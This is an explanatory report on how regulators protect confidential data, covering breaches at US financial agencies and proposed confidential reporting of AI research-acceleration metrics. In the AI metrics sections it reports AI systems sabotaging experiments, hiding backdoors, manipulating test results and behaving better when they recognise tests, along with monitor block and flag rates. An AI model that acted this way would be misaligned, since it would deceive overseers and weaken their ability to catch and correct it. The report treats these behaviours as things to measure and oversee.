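The worst known case happened at the OCC, where intruders used an administrative account that could open other people's mailboxes. The agency did not notice until Microsoft, which hosted the email, warned it on 11 February 2025. It disabled the account the next day, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives. By then the intruders had probably had access for about 21 months, and to about 148,000 emails, according to SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), a letter to the Treasury from four financial trade groups.

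In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC said there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, the acting Comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal warnings. The security firms that the OCC hired found no sign that the intruders had moved into its other systems. The intruders could get supervisory information without doing so, because banks and examiners had put it in emails and attachments.

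Some banks learned how serious the breach was only when Bloomberg reported it in April, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and S&P Global cites media reports that Bank of America did the same. Citigroup, which was under an OCC consent order, kept sharing. The banks had reason to worry because they routinely give the OCC reports on weaknesses in their computer defences, which a thief could use to plan an attack.

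David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' response a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's examination authority. That seems too strong, since examiners working inside the banks still had access to the records. But the episode shows that a data breach can also reduce a regulator's ability to collect more data.

In 2016 hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the SEC's electronic system for company filings, and obtained information that was not yet public. The flaw was in the part of the system that companies use for test filings. The SEC fixed it that year, but did not realise until August 2017 that the hackers might have traded on what they took, according to FIA's *SEC hacked* (2017). Michael Piwowar, an SEC commissioner, said in September 2017 that he had only recently heard of the intrusion (ThinkAdvisor, 2017). The SEC hired more security staff and planned to ask Congress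 for money to modernise its systems. In January 2019 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought charges over trading on stolen filings.

### Employees and accidents

Regulators' own staff can also cause leaks. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises how lenders treat their customers, admitted that one of its examiners had emailed agency records to a personal inbox. The records covered dozens of financial institutions and potentially hundreds of thousands of their customers, according to *CFPB's 'Disturbing' Data Breach Sparks Ire, Credibility Doubts* (Hill, 2023). Two years later the bureau's inspector general found that it still did not properly limit who could open confidential supervisory information (CSI) and had no set process for telling firms about a breach.

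An SEC employee opened an enforcement file from home without permission and let her adult son look at it while she left the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. The SEC's inspector general referred the case to federal prosecutors, who declined to bring charges, according to InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026).

The SEC also published confidential data by mistake. Mutual funds and similar funds report their portfolios on Form N-PORT, and the SEC keeps some of their answers confidential. The SEC's *Statement on Certain Form N-PORT Data* (2025) explains that a software update on 3 February 2025 exposed some of those answers in new filings until 8 May. The SEC removed the data, told the affected funds and ordered a review of EDGAR, its filing system. Anyone who had downloaded the filings in those three months could keep the confidential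 data.

### Officials who leave for the industry

Rohit Bansal joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014 after seven years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed's ethics office had told him in writing that until February 2015 he could not work for Goldman on a bank he had overseen. He gave Goldman the notice, and Goldman assigned him to work on that bank anyway, according to *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*.

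Between July and September, Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed, sent Bansal about 35 confidential documents on about 20 occasions. According to prosecutors, NDTV reported, Bansal forwarded some of them to Goldman colleagues and in one email asked them not to distribute the document. Goldman fired two employees that November.

An earlier case at Goldman involved Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who had once worked at the FDIC. The Federal Reserve alleged that he began receiving confidential supervisory information in 2012 and used it in his work, Financial Advisor reported. The Federal Reserve (2016) found that Goldman staff had used such information in presentations to win clients.

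| Who | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve; no new consulting work requiring the state's confidential information for three years |
| Bansal | Two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and a ban from banking |
| Gross | Probation and community service |
| Jiampietro | A permanent ban from banking, which he accepted in April 2022 |

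Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to stealing government property, the offence the OCC now wants to stop citing in its secrecy rule. The penalties on Goldman were large enough to make a bank improve its controls, but they came after its bankers had used the information. The Federal Reserve announced its case against Jiampietro in August 2016 and closed it with the ban almost six years later (Federal Reserve, 2022).

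### Has Form PF leaked?

There is no publicly confirmed leak of Form PF data. This is a good record for a form that thousands of advisers have filed since 2012 and that several agencies can read. But a leak could have gone undetected, since the OCC did not know about its own breach until Microsoft told it.

The closest known call came in December 2024, when the Treasury learned that hackers had entered its network through a software contractor. US officials blamed the Chinese government, which denied it. The hackers also compromised OFR, the office through which FSOC receives Form PF data, according to Daily Herald's *Treasury’s sanctions office hacked by Chinese government, officials say*. The Treasury said the hackers had obtained unclassified documents. The officials' account doesn't indicate that these included Form PF filings, but it doesn't rule that out, because Form PF data is confidential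 but not classified.

Hedge fund trade groups have warned that a leak of the form's more detailed answers could give rivals a "roadmap" to a fund's strategy, according to Hedgeweek. The SEC and CFTC replied that they had robust protections. The N-PORT error weakens that reassurance, since the SEC exposed fund data without being attacked.

### The July 2026 joint statement

On 16 July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC announced a common approach to "highly sensitive" examination material. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a bank's systems), technical details of specific security weaknesses, and succession plans.

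A bank can tell its examiners that it considers a document highly sensitive. The examiners discuss this with the bank and then decide how to review the document. They can read it at the bank, view it remotely on the bank's own system, or accept a redacted or summarised version. If they later decide they need a copy for the official record, they can take one with their superiors' approval. This approach also applies to community banks.

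The trade groups' June 2025 letter had asked for much more, as the table shows.

| Trade groups' request | Agencies' answer in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Notice of a breach within 72 hours | Yes, but the clock starts only when the agency has worked out which banks are affected |
| Let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems | Examiners will consider it case by case |
| Delete the highly sensitive data that agencies already hold | No commitment |
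| Hold agencies to the same security standards as banks | No commitment beyond the standards that already apply to them |
| Suspend information requests after a breach | No commitment |
| Merge overlapping examinations | No commitment |

The promise to notify banks within 72 hours is weaker than the press release suggests. The FDIC (2026) said in the release that banks would hear within 72 hours of discovery. Under the statement itself, the 72 hours start only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC confirmed its email breach on 12 February 2025 and was still reviewing the stolen messages in mid-April to learn what was in them, so under the new wording the 72 hours might not have started for many banks even then. By contrast, banks must report their own serious computer incidents to these agencies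 within 36 hours.

The statement also gives banks no grounds to sue over a late notice, because it says that it creates no legally enforceable right against the agencies. A bank can take a disagreement about sensitive documents to its main federal regulator, but that agency's examiners made the disputed decision.

The American Bankers Association still called the changes "meaningful progress", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The industry's own advice in SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) goes further. It recommends that banks not hand over succession plans at all, and that they withhold penetration test results and detailed network diagrams if a leak would pose significant operational risks. Withholding these documents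 would reduce the damage from a leak, but a bank with poor defences has the most to gain from withholding its test results. Examiners also need to judge whether a bank's managers are competent, and it is reasonable for them to consider who would replace those managers.

### What safer designs cost the analyst

**Viewing data at the firm.** If examiners read records on the firm's premises or its own system, the agency has no copy for a hacker to steal. However, analysts can't easily compare data across firms. Kruttli and colleagues could study March 2020 because the filings of many hedge funds were in one place, and visiting each fund would have made that work very slow. SIFMA recommends that firms' systems record what examiners view and block copying. This helps to catch a dishonest examiner, but it also shows the firm what the examiner is interested in. The agency also depends on the firm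 to preserve old versions. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its liquidity test, and an examiner without a copy of the earlier test would have had trouble showing what had changed.

Giving access only to named analysts would have made it harder for the CFPB and SEC employees to misuse the data, and it leaves people who move to the industry with less to take with them. But it also makes it less likely that someone will see what the data means, which was the problem with LTCM's accounts at the CFTC.

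A firm can reduce the harm from a leak by sending less detail, such as totals, samples or redacted documents. But these can hide large differences in risk, as they did in simulations by Flood and colleagues. If the firm chooses the sample, it can also leave out the worst cases, perhaps without meaning to. SIFMA prefers screenshots to spreadsheets because it is harder to extract data from them, but this also makes it harder for the analyst to extract the data.

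Deleting reports sooner reduces the number of old reports an intruder could steal, but it doesn't protect those that arrive during the intrusion. Suppose an agency receives one report a month and keeps each for ten years. An intruder who stays for 21 months, as at the OCC, could collect 120 old reports and 21 new ones. If the agency kept reports for one year, the intruder would get 12 old ones and the same 21 new ones. Shorter retention also removes the history that analysts need to see trends or to check, after a failure, what officials knew.

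Having officials read the data at the firm is the strongest of these protections against a break-in at the agency, but it does little about officials who change employers, because they can remember what they read. Bansal's case suggests that a cooling-off period (a temporary ban on working on certain matters after leaving) needs to be enforced against the new employer, since Goldman had the restriction in writing.

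### Why AI developers' figures would attract spies

In their letter, the trade groups call agency systems attractive targets because they are "concentrated repositories" of information on many firms. An AI regulator would hold data on far fewer firms, but each firm would matter more. A foreign intelligence service could learn several useful things from the four kinds of figures that Chan and colleagues suggest for confidential reporting. How a company divided its computing power would show which lines of research it was prioritizing. Reports of AI systems subverting research would point to weak controls. Figures on AI's role in major decisions would show how much a company depended on its models.

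Each company knows its own figures, but the regulator would have them for all the leading developers and could compare them. This comparison is the main reason to collect the figures centrally, and it would be equally useful to a rival government. In the Treasury case, officials said the Chinese government was especially interested in which Chinese entities the United States might sanction, and that even unclassified documents could help it. A government that wants advance notice of sanctions would presumably also want to know how fast American AI research is moving.

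A spy would probably prefer a company's models or code to a table of percentages, and would look for them at the company. Stolen figures also go out of date. A stolen earnings report is worth little to a trader once the company publishes it, though figures on how a company divides its computing power might stay informative for months. Giving an agency a copy adds the most risk when the agency's security is worse than the company's, or when the figures are detailed enough to reveal particular projects.

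An AI regulator would have much less data to protect than the SEC, whose staff handle reports on more than 50,000 private funds. A few figures from a few companies would fit on a page, so the regulator could keep them on a separate system, ban them from email and let only a few analysts see them. But one photograph of that page could then expose all the figures. Staff turnover would also be hard to manage, because the companies are likely to want to hire the people who understand AI research well enough to interpret the figures. With so few developers, an official who left for one would usually be joining a competitor of the others.

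SIFMA describes a compromise that would suit AI regulation: examiners see the complete records at the firm, and the agency receives only a sample or a summary. An AI regulator could keep a short series of comparable numbers and send staff to read the incident reports and computing logs behind them. It would have to pay for the visits, and it would need a rule requiring companies to preserve the originals, because analysts might later need logs they had not copied.

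## Which AI research metrics could be reported, and could totals be published?

Form PF can require every adviser to report the size of its funds because all funds' assets are measured in dollars. AI research has no equivalent measure yet, so a regulator would have to choose among several imperfect ones. It would also have to decide whether to publish totals, which is harder with a handful of companies than with the nearly 4,000 advisers covered by the SEC's Private Funds Statistics.

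### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues group their fourteen metrics by how a company would collect them: experiments on AI systems, surveys of researchers, monitoring of work in progress, or company records. The sensitivity ratings in the table are theirs.

| Group | Metric | What a filing would contain | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on AI research tasks | Test scores, or the length of task AI can complete | Low |
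| | AI compared with people and mixed teams | Gap in performance between the groups | Low to moderate |
| | Tests of oversight | Percentage of staged sabotage attempts that monitors catch | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misbehaviour | Results of tests for deception, sabotage or cheating | Low to moderate |
| | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
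| Surveys | Staff views of AI | Self-reported speedup or hours saved | Low |
| | AI in high-stakes decisions | Survey answers for each decision | High |
| Monitoring | Researchers' time | Percentage of time spent on each activity | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI's work | Percentage of outputs with defects, by level of human review | Moderate to high |
| | Subversion incidents | Number and severity | Moderate to high |
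| Company records | Headcount and performance | Researchers by team and seniority, and how widely their performance varies | Moderate to high |
| | Distribution of compute | Computing power used for each activity | High |
| | Capital share | Percentage of research spending that goes to computing | Moderate |
| | Permission lists | What AI may do, and the approval each action needs | Moderate to high |

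Companies already publish many test scores, because good ones help them sell models and recruit staff. But a test measures what AI can do under set conditions, and a regulator would also want to know what the company uses it for. Test questions can leak into training data, and a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. Trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams are closer to real work, but they cost more, and results may change from one year to the next only because the participants are different.

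To test its oversight, a company tells an AI system to misbehave in a copy of the system's working environment, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and counts how often the monitors notice. This measures how good the monitors are, but not whether the system would misbehave without being told to. Companies can test for that separately, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

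Compute efficiency is the closest of the fourteen to a measure of overall progress. If a company needs half as much computing power this year to reach last year's score, its efficiency has doubled. The metric cannot separate AI's contribution from that of better data or larger training runs. It also doesn't measure the best score a company can reach, which could stay at 75% on a test while the computing power needed to score 50% fell every year.

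Staff surveys are cheap to run, but the answers are hard to trust. Researchers may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, then stop noticing the help once they are used to it. They may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because it is no longer part of their job. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

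The metrics outside the four candidates use data from inside the company. Software could record how researchers divide their day between tasks such as writing code and checking code that AI wrote, though it wouldn't measure how tiring the checking is and might alarm staff. A company could count the defects in a random sample of AI-made code and analyses, but people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a research paper. Headcount might fall as AI takes over work, or rise because each researcher has become more productive. A permission list contains the official rules, which managers may often waive.

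### The four candidates for confidential reporting

The metric on high-stakes decisions covers choices such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power among teams, and releasing a model. The people involved would fill in a short survey, perhaps as part of the company's existing sign-off. They would tick boxes for what AI did: propose options, analyse data, draft the memo, flag a risk that changed the decision, or recommend something that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they checked its work. From the answers, a regulator could calculate, for example, the percentage of decisions in which people adopted AI's recommendation without significant changes. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly sensitive because it probably reveals a company's strategy and how it makes decisions.

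That percentage could mislead because the company would decide which decisions count as high-stakes, so it could dilute the figure with routine ones. Nearly everyone may soon use AI to draft memos, which would make that category uninformative. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it alongside the defect rate, because a rise in both would be a serious concern. But defects are not among their four candidates for government reporting, so a regulator that copied their list couldn't make that comparison.

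Subversion incidents occur when an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The metric is a count with a severity rating based on the damage done or the damage a successful attempt would have caused. For each incident, the company would record the date, the model, the task, how much freedom the system had, how staff caught the attempt, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood an instruction. Chan and colleagues rate the data as moderately to highly sensitive.

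The number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on what it counts as one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's monitoring figures for August 2026. One monitor checks AI agents' actions before they happen. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second monitor reviews completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic could therefore report more than 21,000 blocked actions a month, about 440,000 flagged transcripts, or about 220 transcripts that reached a person. None of these is a count of deliberate subversion. The number could also fall because AI systems had become better at hiding, or rise because the company had begun using a better monitor. Dividing incidents by the number of agent actions would at least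 stop a company from looking worse merely because it used more agents.

Companies would report the distribution of compute as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the percentage of the total, that goes to each activity. Chan and colleagues list several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the company's own use) and serving customers. Companies already track their computing closely to control costs, so the main work would be sorting jobs into common categories, which software could help with. Internal inference should grow if AI agents are doing more of the research, but it may also grow simply because the company is growing. Automation is a more likely explanation if internal inference doubles while customer use stays flat than if both double.

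The split of computing power between activities can mislead when a technical advance cuts the computing that one activity needs, or when investors press a company to sell more and use less itself. Two companies may also classify the same work differently. For example, an agent that runs an experiment could count as either "experiments" or "internal inference". IFP, a think tank that published its own list of metrics in August 2026, would like companies to compare the computing power used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones. That ratio is closer to what a regulator wants to know. Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive because it shows rivals how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the first stage of training.

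Capital share is the simplest of the four to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on computing for research, $2 billion on researchers' pay and nothing else has a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over work that people used to do, the share should rise. But if the price of computing goes up by a third, the same company pays $8 billion for it and the share rises to 80%, with no change in who does the research. If the company instead doubles its researchers' pay to keep them from leaving, the share falls to 60%. This could easily happen while automation is advancing, because Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete. Capital share is probably the easiest of the four metrics to misread, but it is also the easiest to require, because companies already hold the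 data for their budgets and taxes and the metric is only moderately sensitive.

### Why speedup is not yet a standard unit

None of the four is a speedup, although speedup is what officials most want to know. Amdahl's law, used in the earlier example of a worker's speedup, gives the speedup for any job as S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is AI's share of the work, measured by the time it took before AI, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster, the remaining 20% takes as long as before and the 80% shrinks to 8%, so the job takes 28% of its old time and goes about 3.6 times faster. The company could truthfully report "80%", "10 times" or "3.6 times". If it tracked how its researchers spend their time now, it could also report 29% (8 divided by 28), the share that goes to the AI-assisted part.

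The overall speedup also depends on when the share is measured. If 80% is the share of researchers' time that goes to AI-assisted tasks today, after the speedup, then each hour includes 12 minutes of unaided work and 48 minutes that produce what once took 8 hours. The hour yields 8.2 hours of old work, so the overall speedup is 8.2. Companies with overall speedups of 3.6 and 8.2 would therefore give the same answers on a form that asked only for "the share of work AI does" and "how much faster".

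The formula also shows why research can speed up suddenly even when automation rises steadily. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, raising that share from 50% to 59% raises the speedup from 2 to about 2.4, but raising it from 90% to 99% raises the speedup from 10 to about 100. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A regulator that tracked only the share might therefore see little change when progress was speeding up most.

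Amdahl's law is already relevant inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. A speedup in coding is therefore larger than the speedup in research.

The developers' own safety policies use different measures. Chan and colleagues quote an Anthropic threshold based on compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A company could reach one threshold and not the other, because Anthropic's concerns the pace of the whole field and OpenAI's concerns help to a single researcher.

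Speedups are also awkward to combine. Fund assets can be added, so a $2 billion fund and a $4 billion fund hold $6 billion between them. If one AI company researches twice as fast as before and another four times as fast, the simple average is 3. But if a project used to take each company 12 months, it now takes them 6 and 3 months, an average of 4.5 months, which is only about 2.7 times as fast. A regulator would have to choose one method and explain it.

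A common unit may still be possible. IFP suggests measuring each company's progress in "effective compute", which expresses an improvement as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. If a better training method helps as much as doubling the computing power would, effective compute has doubled. Companies could then compare its current growth rate with its rate in a fixed base period, but they would first have to agree on that period and on how to convert test scores into computing power.

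### What the companies and METR reported in 2026

The best-known figures of 2026 use several different units. Anthropic published its code figures in June, which The Decoder and The Next Web reported, and its index in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, the same month. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Many of its figures appear in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

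| Who and when | Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Over 80% | Share of new code that Claude wrote | A share of output, not a speed |
| Anthropic, June | 8 times | Code per engineer per day | More code may not mean as much more progress |
| OpenAI, September | "Automated research intern" reached | Whether AI can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days | A milestone that OpenAI judged for itself |
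| Anthropic, September | 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Claude did the rating |
| Anthropic staff, October | Up to 12 times | Researchers' own working speed | Informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Growth in test scores compared with an earlier period | Left out newer unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 times | Growth in test scores compared with an earlier period | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

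The 26% is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work rated AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The AL4 share had been under 1% in February. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI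 R&D work*, Anthropic itself points out that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The index does not measure speed, though Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest sign yet that AI can help to speed up the development of future models. If the percentages reflect how long the work took before AI, making only the 26% instant would give an overall speedup of just 1.35, while making the whole 90% almost instant would give a speedup of about 10. The index is compatible with anything in between, or with no speedup if people spend as long supervising the work as they once spent doing it.

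Anthropic published compute figures at the same time, and they show how easily percentages can be reported against the wrong total. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the power for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary reported these figures as a range, 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources, but they are percentages of two different totals, neither of which includes the computing power used to serve customers. Anthropic also cautions that some safety research needs more human expertise than computing power, so the percentages may understate the company's safety effort.

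The eightfold rise in code is the easiest of these figures to mistake for a research speedup. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, assumes in a post that coding cannot replace engineers' other work. If they used to spend half their time coding and half on other work that every piece of code requires, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise suggests they now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. Some of it will be useful, but on average it is probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

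OpenAI's milestone does not include a multiple. It defines the "intern" as a system that works under human direction while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That figure would fit a reporting form better than the milestone because officials could track it over time.

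METR came closest to measuring overall progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and to researchers. They found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be near 1.3 or 3 times.

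METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.7 times. METR gave the staff polls little weight because people had answered with little effort and one person's speedup does not translate directly into the company's. The polls and the index differ by a factor of about six, though both come from the same company and month.

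The 1.9 also depends on choices that a reporting rule would have to make for everyone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR also thinks growth may have been unusually slow in the base period, which would make any later period look fast. IFP noted in August that Epoch AI's own testing showed no recent speedup.

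Unreleased models make a large difference to the measured speedup. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Claude Opus 5.5 document had put the speedup at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. Outsiders can test only released models, so they would have missed some of the evidence for the higher figure. This is a good reason for a filing to cover internal models, and also why a company would want the filing kept confidential.

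When a company's estimate is uncertain and close to a threshold, the company has some choice in how to describe it. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but held that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An adviser with $1.4 billion in hedge fund assets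 can tell that it is below a $1.5 billion threshold, but nobody can tell whether a speedup with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is above or below 2, so a form should ask for the interval as well as the estimate.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive and that revealing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic evidently considered the headline number less sensitive than the explanation behind it, but officials would need that explanation to judge the number.

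A small staff could carry out checks of this depth. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. An agency that repeated these checks twice a year at five developers would need about 280 person-weeks a year, or about six full-time staff. It would probably need more people at first, since every company keeps its records differently.

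### When a total gives away a company's figure

The industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues suggest would hide individual firms' figures only if nobody could work out those figures from the totals. Statistical agencies test for this with the p-percent rule, which treats a total as unsafe if subtracting the two largest firms' figures leaves less than *p*% of the largest firm's figure.

The rule assumes that the second-largest firm, which knows its own figure, is trying to estimate the largest firm's. Suppose three AI companies use 60, 35 and 5 units of computing power for internal inference, and the regulator publishes the total of 100. The second company can subtract its own 35 to get 65, the combined use of the other two. If it guesses 65 for the largest, it is off by about 8%. With *p* set at 10, the smallest company's figure would have to be at least 6, or 10% of the largest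 company's, so the total fails the rule.

| Companies' figures | Remainder after the two largest | 10% of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 35, 5 | 5 | 6 | Unsafe |
| 50, 30, 20 | 20 | 5 | Safe |
| 60, 35, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 6 | Unsafe |

Adding more companies to a total doesn't help much if the added companies are all small. IFP names seven leading US developers, but a total for all seven would still be unsafe to publish if two of them did nearly all the research. An agency would have to apply the test separately to every number it published, because the total for all computing power could pass while the total for internal inference failed.

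Passing the test does not protect a company from two rivals that share their figures. In the 50, 30 and 20 example, any two companies can add their figures and subtract the sum from 100 to learn the third exactly. An investor, a supplier or a former employee who knows two of the figures could do the same. Voluntary publication by one company can also expose another's figure. If the largest company announced its 50, each of the others could subtract that and its own figure from the total to learn the remaining one.

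The p-percent rule is also designed for quantities that add up, but most of the proposed metrics are percentages. Suppose three companies have an average capital share of 90%, and one of them knows that its own is 80%. The other two shares must then add up to 190%, and since neither can exceed 100%, both must be at least 90%. An average near 0% or 100% reveals much more about individual companies than one in the middle. The median of three figures is one company's exact figure, published without its name, and so are the lowest and highest figures in a published range.

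Published totals could also reveal a company's figure when companies join or leave. Suppose the total for three companies is 100 in one quarter, a fourth company starts reporting, and the next total is 115. If outsiders think the original three grew by between 0 and 5 units, the newcomer's figure must be between 10 and 15. Outsiders would often know when a company joined, because it might start reporting when it announced a model large enough to bring it under the rule. A merger or a company's departure would expose a figure in the same way. Statisticians like to publish both old and new versions of a series when its coverage changes, but here the difference between the two would be exactly the newcomer's figure.

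A total is meaningful only if companies measure the same thing. If one developer counts its research agents under "experiments" and another counts them under "internal inference", neither total will cover the same activities for both companies. The regulator would need common definitions before publishing even a total.

### Ranges, delays and indices

The simplest protection is to publish a range. In the 60, 35 and 5 example, the agency could state only that the total was between 90 and 110. The second company would then not know whether the largest company's figure was near 55 or 75, a much wider gap than if the agency published the exact total. The public would also learn less, because the total could rise by 20% without leaving the range. A series of ranges can still reveal information. If the published range moves from 90–110 to 110–130 in a quarter when everyone expected slow growth,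 the total is probably just above 110.

Delaying publication makes the figures less useful to rivals but no harder to work out. The SEC's private fund statistics lag by six months or more, which is tolerable for following an industry's size, but AI research is changing too quickly for that. With a six-month delay, the public would have learned in August 2026 that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work, when the current figure was 26%. A long delay would suit historians and researchers, while officials worked from the current filings. It might also suit compute figures, because last year's spending plans reveal less about a company's next model than current plans do.

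An index publishes changes without the amounts. The regulator could set the first quarter's total at 100 and then report only growth. If it calculated growth only from companies that had reported in both quarters, a new company's arrival would not move the index, which would protect newcomers. Rivals could still learn something. Suppose three companies' figures rise from 50, 30 and 20 to 60, 33 and 27, so the index goes from 100 to 120. If the second company knows that it accounts for about 30% of the total, it can work out that the other two together grew by about 24%. It cannot tell how much each grew, but if the third company were very small, the combined figure would be close to the largest company's growth.

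The four candidate metrics would need different treatment. Compute totals would be the most dangerous to publish, because compute figures are easy to add across companies and a few companies probably dominate them. A delayed index would be safer. The regulator could publish an industry-wide capital share once a year as a range, such as 70% to 80%. It would have to divide the industry's total computing costs by its total research spending, so the result would mostly reflect the largest companies.

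Incident counts seem best suited to publication as a total. A yearly count by severity would reveal little about any company's strategy, and a rival that had no incidents would learn only that others had some. But a total of zero would disclose every company's figure, and if only two companies reported, each could work out the other's. The agency would also have to publish how many agent actions the companies had monitored, so that readers could tell an increase in misbehaviour from an increase in monitoring.

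Data on major decisions are the hardest to pool because each company may make only a few in a year, so the total number could reveal how many large training runs were under way. The regulator could publish a yearly percentage without the number of decisions, for example that companies adopted AI's recommendation largely unchanged in between a quarter and a half of major decisions. Readers could not then tell whether the figure was based on 12 decisions or 200.

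## What confidential reporting do AI laws and bills already require?

No AI law now in force requires a company to tell officials how much AI speeds up its research. California and the European Union do require developers to send officials confidential material on the dangers of their models, and New York will follow in January 2027. Congress is considering several stricter bills, one of which would give developers a week to report evidence that AI can speed up AI research.

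### California's quarterly summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, these large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

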